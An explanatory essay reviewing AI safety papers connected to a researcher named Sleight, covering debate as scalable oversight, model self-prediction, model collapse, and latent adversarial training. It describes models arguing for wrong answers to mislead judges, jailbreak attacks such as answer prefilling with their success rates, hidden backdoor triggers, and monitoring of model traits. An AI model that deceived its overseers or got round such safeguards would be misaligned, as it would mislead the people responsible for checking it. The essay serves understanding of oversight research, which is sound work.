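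Four papers from 2024 give a good idea of the work. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tests whether a judge can find the truth by listening to two better-informed AI models argue. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) examines whether models know things about themselves that other models can't learn. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) examines whether developers can avoid model collapse. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) is about finding a better way to remove harmful behavior. The table adds two papers from 2025 that Sleight connects with the Anthropic Fellows Program.

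| Paper | Date | Senior researchers | Program credited | Sleight's credited part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | February 2024 | Samuel Bowman, Tim Rocktäschel, Ethan Perez | MATS, for funding two authors | Not an author; thanked for comments on early versions |
| *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* | April 2024 | Diyi Yang, David Donoho, Sanmi Koyejo | None | Co-author, no role given |
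| *Latent Adversarial Training* | July 2024 | Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Ethan Perez | MATS, and Astra for one author | Co-author; project management |
| *Looking Inward* | October 2024 | Owain Evans, Ethan Perez | Astra, for the first author | Co-author; research management, advice and feedback |
| *Persona Vectors* | July 2025 | Owain Evans, Jack Lindsey | Anthropic Fellows, according to Sleight | Co-author |
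| *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* | July 2025 | Joe Benton, Ethan Perez | Anthropic Fellows, according to Sleight | Co-author |

### Debate

The debate paper is about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument alone could still recognize it once the other AI had pointed it out.

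To test this, Khan and colleagues needed debaters who knew more than the judge, and questions with known answers. They used hard reading comprehension questions about science fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words). Only the debaters could read the story. For each question, one debater had to defend the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. They wrote their arguments at the same time, in three rounds of up to 150 words each, and saw each other's earlier arguments before the next round.

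A debater defending a wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to know. The debaters therefore had a tool that marked a quote as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the judges were told to trust only verified quotes.

The main comparison was with "consultancy", in which a single model must defend one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it. Khan and colleagues also tested judges who saw only the question and the two answers, and compared all the judges without access to the story with judges who could read it.

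| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

The human results come from 21 judges, who made 953 judgments in the test phase. Consultants who defended the wrong answer often misled them, most commonly because the judge failed to get the important quotes out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply those quotes. When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

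The title refers to a second result, that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the most convincing. This helped debaters on both sides, but it helped those with the right answer more. Doing the same with consultants made judges less accurate. The debate result could be useful in training, because a developer who doesn't know the right answer can still reward a model for persuading judges.

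The title is broader than the evidence, though. The judges' only disadvantage was that they couldn't read the story, whereas a future AI might also reason better than the person checking it. Checking quotes against a short story is much easier than checking evidence in a scientific dispute. Khan and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that they tested models whose training had inclined them to be honest.

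A paper by Khan and colleagues won a Best Paper award at ICML 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences. Sleight counts it among the outputs of his London teams. MATS claims "contributions" to it under its Summer 2024 cohort, although the preprint came out that February. The program did fund part of the work of John Hughes, who ran the experiments with model judges, and Dan Valentine, who ran those with human judges. Perez was an adviser and came up with many of the experiments. Sleight appears in the paper only as one of six people thanked for commenting on early versions, and he leaves it off his own list in *Research*. He may well have helped Hughes or Valentine as part of his job, but the paper contains no record of this.

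### What later work found about debate

Debate's advantage over consultancy partly depends on how often the consultant is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate in three sets of experiments, including this one, in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would mislead its judge much less often, so debate would have fewer errors to correct.

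Newer experiments also suggest that debate doesn't help every judge. In one comparison from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The two models started at almost the same accuracy, so a developer couldn't have used it to predict which one debate would help.

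Weak judges may find a debate between two skilled models too hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative in which the two models work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The result for the weakest judges is a problem for debate, because oversight is most necessary when the judge is much weaker than the models. But two models that reach a consensus could both be wrong, and neither would then point out the error to the judge.

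Researchers have also started to study debate as a way of training models, which Khan and colleagues left for later. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate helps a weaker judge reward a stronger model's answers more accurately. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system got stronger.

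Much of the recent research on "debate" covers a different kind, in which models discuss a problem among themselves to solve it. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 such studies, none with human debaters. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) found that when different models debated in a group, most of the improvement came from weaker models adopting a stronger model's answers. That is a reason to ask the stronger model directly, but it gives little evidence about whether debate helps an outside judge who can't tell which side is right.

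### Whether models can predict themselves

Binder and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's statements about itself can come from anything other than its training data. If so, people might one day learn about a model's goals, or whether it is suffering, by asking it.

Their test uses facts that are easy to check. Suppose a model would complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask what the second character of its response to that phrase would be. The right answer is "u". They ask about a property of the response because otherwise the model could complete the phrase as usual. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

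Models were bad at this at first, so Binder and colleagues fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behavior. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. GPT-4o could have learned its habits from the examples, as an outside observer would, so the improvement alone isn't evidence of introspection. To test this, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior and compared the two.

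| | Accuracy at predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy at predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could. GPT-4o was the more capable of the two, so if only the examples mattered, it should have predicted Llama at least as well as Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap.

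In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without describing the new behavior to it. Its predictions about itself matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. So it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

But the effect was narrow. It almost disappeared in GPT-3.5. The models also couldn't predict properties of longer responses, like the main character's name in a story they would write, better than guessing the most common answer would. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% against 74.5%). The training also didn't consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge.

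Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would say and then reading off the second character. This would explain why it fails when the response is too long to work out in one step. They admit that the ability has no practical use yet, since anyone who wants to know how a model would respond can just run it.

Evans had the original idea and supervised the project, and Perez helped start it. Felix Binder worked on it as an Astra fellow. Sleight, whose affiliation is given as MATS in the author list, "provided research management and advice, and feedback". That line from the contribution statement is the clearest description of a research manager's work in any of these papers.

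### What later work found about introspection

Researchers still disagree about why models predict themselves better than other models do. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Song and colleagues, points out that differences in training may give one model an advantage without any introspection. Song and colleagues found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. If a near-copy of Llama could predict Llama just as well as Llama does, it would be odd to call Llama's self-prediction introspection, because the copy has no access to what is happening inside the original.

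The advantage seems to be real. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues found in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) that models generally predicted their own behavior better than other models could, without special training. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the result in *Looking Inward* shows access to something an outsider lacks. But they argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states, and that a model simulating its answer is only doing its usual computation and using the result.

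The most direct follow-up is *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which repeated this kind of training on four newer model families. The models got better at predicting their response to a particular prompt, but no more accurate about how they tend to behave across situations. Binder and colleagues had hoped that training on easily checked facts would carry over to questions about goals and feelings, which now seems less likely given this result.

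Other researchers now test introspection by changing a model's internal activity and asking whether it detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected it about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a detection rate of up to 95.5% in models with a little extra training for the task.

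These models may only be detecting that something is unusual. When Singh and colleagues used an odd prompt to push four other models towards a concept, the models often reported tampering with their internal activity. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activity at one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, but a simple classifier could find the altered sentence more often than chance even in an untrained network. So a model could pass this test by detecting an obvious trace, without being able to report on its reasoning in general.

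### Replacing or keeping the data

The model collapse paper was a response to a worry about the internet filling up with AI-generated text. In several earlier studies, researchers had trained a model, used its output to train the next one, and repeated this until the models became useless. Most of them discarded the old data each time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it was more realistic to add new text to the old data than to replace it, and compared the two approaches.

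They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size to help train the next one. The models got steadily worse when each new collection replaced the existing data, but stayed as good or improved slightly when it was added to that data.

A version of the problem with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows why. Let *d* be the number of input variables, *T* the number of data points in each generation and *σ*² the variance of the noise. The first model, trained on real data, has an expected error of

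*c* = *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

If each generation's data replace the last, every new model inherits the previous errors and adds its own, so the error after *n* generations is *c* × *n*. If the data accumulate, generation *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the data. Its noise moves the fitted line by 1/*i* as much, and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The total is

*c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

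which never exceeds *c* × *π*²/6, or about 1.64*c*.

For example, with 10 input variables, 111 data points per generation and a noise variance of 1, *c* is 10/100 = 0.1.

| Generation | Error if data are replaced | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.155 |
| No limit | Grows forever | 0.164 |

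Accumulating also means training on more data, which could be why it works. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced all the old data with synthetic data but made each new set larger. The language models still got worse, though more slowly. In the regression, with the same change, the error would grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*, reaching about 0.29 in the tenth generation of this example. More data therefore helps, but it isn't enough without the original data.

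The result is more modest than "avoiding collapse" might suggest. In the regression, accumulated synthetic data can still raise the error by up to 64% compared with real data alone. In an experiment with generated pictures of faces, the error kept rising even when the data accumulated, and details like glasses disappeared. The language models were also tiny. Still, the paper shows that the most alarming predictions depended on throwing the real data away, which developers have little reason to do.

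Sleight is one of four authors listed under Constellation, and the paper marks those four as having made equal contributions. Perez is not an author. The paper doesn't mention Sleight's Astra fellowship or describe what he did.

### A project with Stephen Casper

Sleight worked with a different mentor, Stephen Casper of MIT, on the latent adversarial training paper. Casper advised it jointly with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and Perez was also an adviser. Developers often train models to refuse harmful prompts, but the harmful abilities can remain, and a new kind of prompt can bring them out. Sheshadri and colleagues changed the model's internal activity to push it towards a harmful answer, and trained it to give a good answer anyway. Against Llama 3, an attack that writes the start of the model's answer worked 49% of the time before training, 14% after ordinary refusal training and 7% when they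 added their method. The method also helped to remove hidden triggers and dangerous knowledge, although models could recover much of that knowledge after repeated training on two examples. All the models had under 10 billion parameters, and some jailbreaks still worked. Five of the six core contributors were at MATS, and the contribution statement credits Sleight with project management.

Most of Sleight's other papers from 2024 are about jailbreaks, defenses against them, and AI control.

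### The Anthropic Fellows papers

In 2025, Sleight continued this kind of work through the Anthropic Fellows Program. *Persona Vectors*, which he wrote with Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Evans and Lindsey, identifies patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers can use to monitor and control its character traits. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and 13 co-authors, including Sleight and Perez, found tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. Gema, Alexander Hägele, Sleight and Perez worked together again on *The Hot Mess of AI*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, according to ML Anthology.

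Sleight also named *Subliminal Learning* among the papers he was proud to have been "a part of" through the program, but dblp doesn't list it under his name. As with the debate paper, he seems to count projects he supported as well as those he co-authored.
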